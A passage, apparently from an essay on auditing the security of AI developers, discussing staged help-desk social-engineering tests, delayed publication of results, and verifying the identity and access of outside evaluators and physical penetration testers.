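so nearly three times out of four the company would appear to have a perfect record. A short program that reads all 1,000 entries would find all five, provided that nobody has altered the log. It wouldn't find a grant for which an impostor had used two stolen accounts, so the staged attempts are still necessary.

If testers deceived the help desk in 30 of 100 calls, publishing that result immediately would encourage real attackers to try. The auditor could instead give the developer, say, 90 days to improve, then repeat the test and publish both results. The developer would have to agree to this in advance, because a company that can veto publication will be tempted to release only good results.

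Posing as an outside evaluator is a good disguise for an impostor, because most staff won't recognise real evaluators and evaluators have a legitimate reason to ask probing questions. OpenAI's testers for GPT-4o had access to unfinished versions of the model for several months before launch, and evaluators who work on site at a developer may also need a badge, an account and sensitive documents.

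A developer should therefore confirm each evaluator's identity with the evaluator's organisation, using contact details it already has, and enrol the evaluator in person. Evaluators need their own hardware keys and permissions that expire. They usually don't need to change a model or approve anyone else's changes, so their accounts shouldn't allow either. These checks could give the developer a way to obstruct an unwelcome evaluator by finding fault with their paperwork. The two organisations can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand what access the evaluator will get and how quickly.

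Staged break-ins need the same care, because a real intruder caught by a guard can claim to be one of the auditor's testers and may even show a letter saying so. The guard should ignore any phone number in the letter and call the person the company has put in charge of the test.
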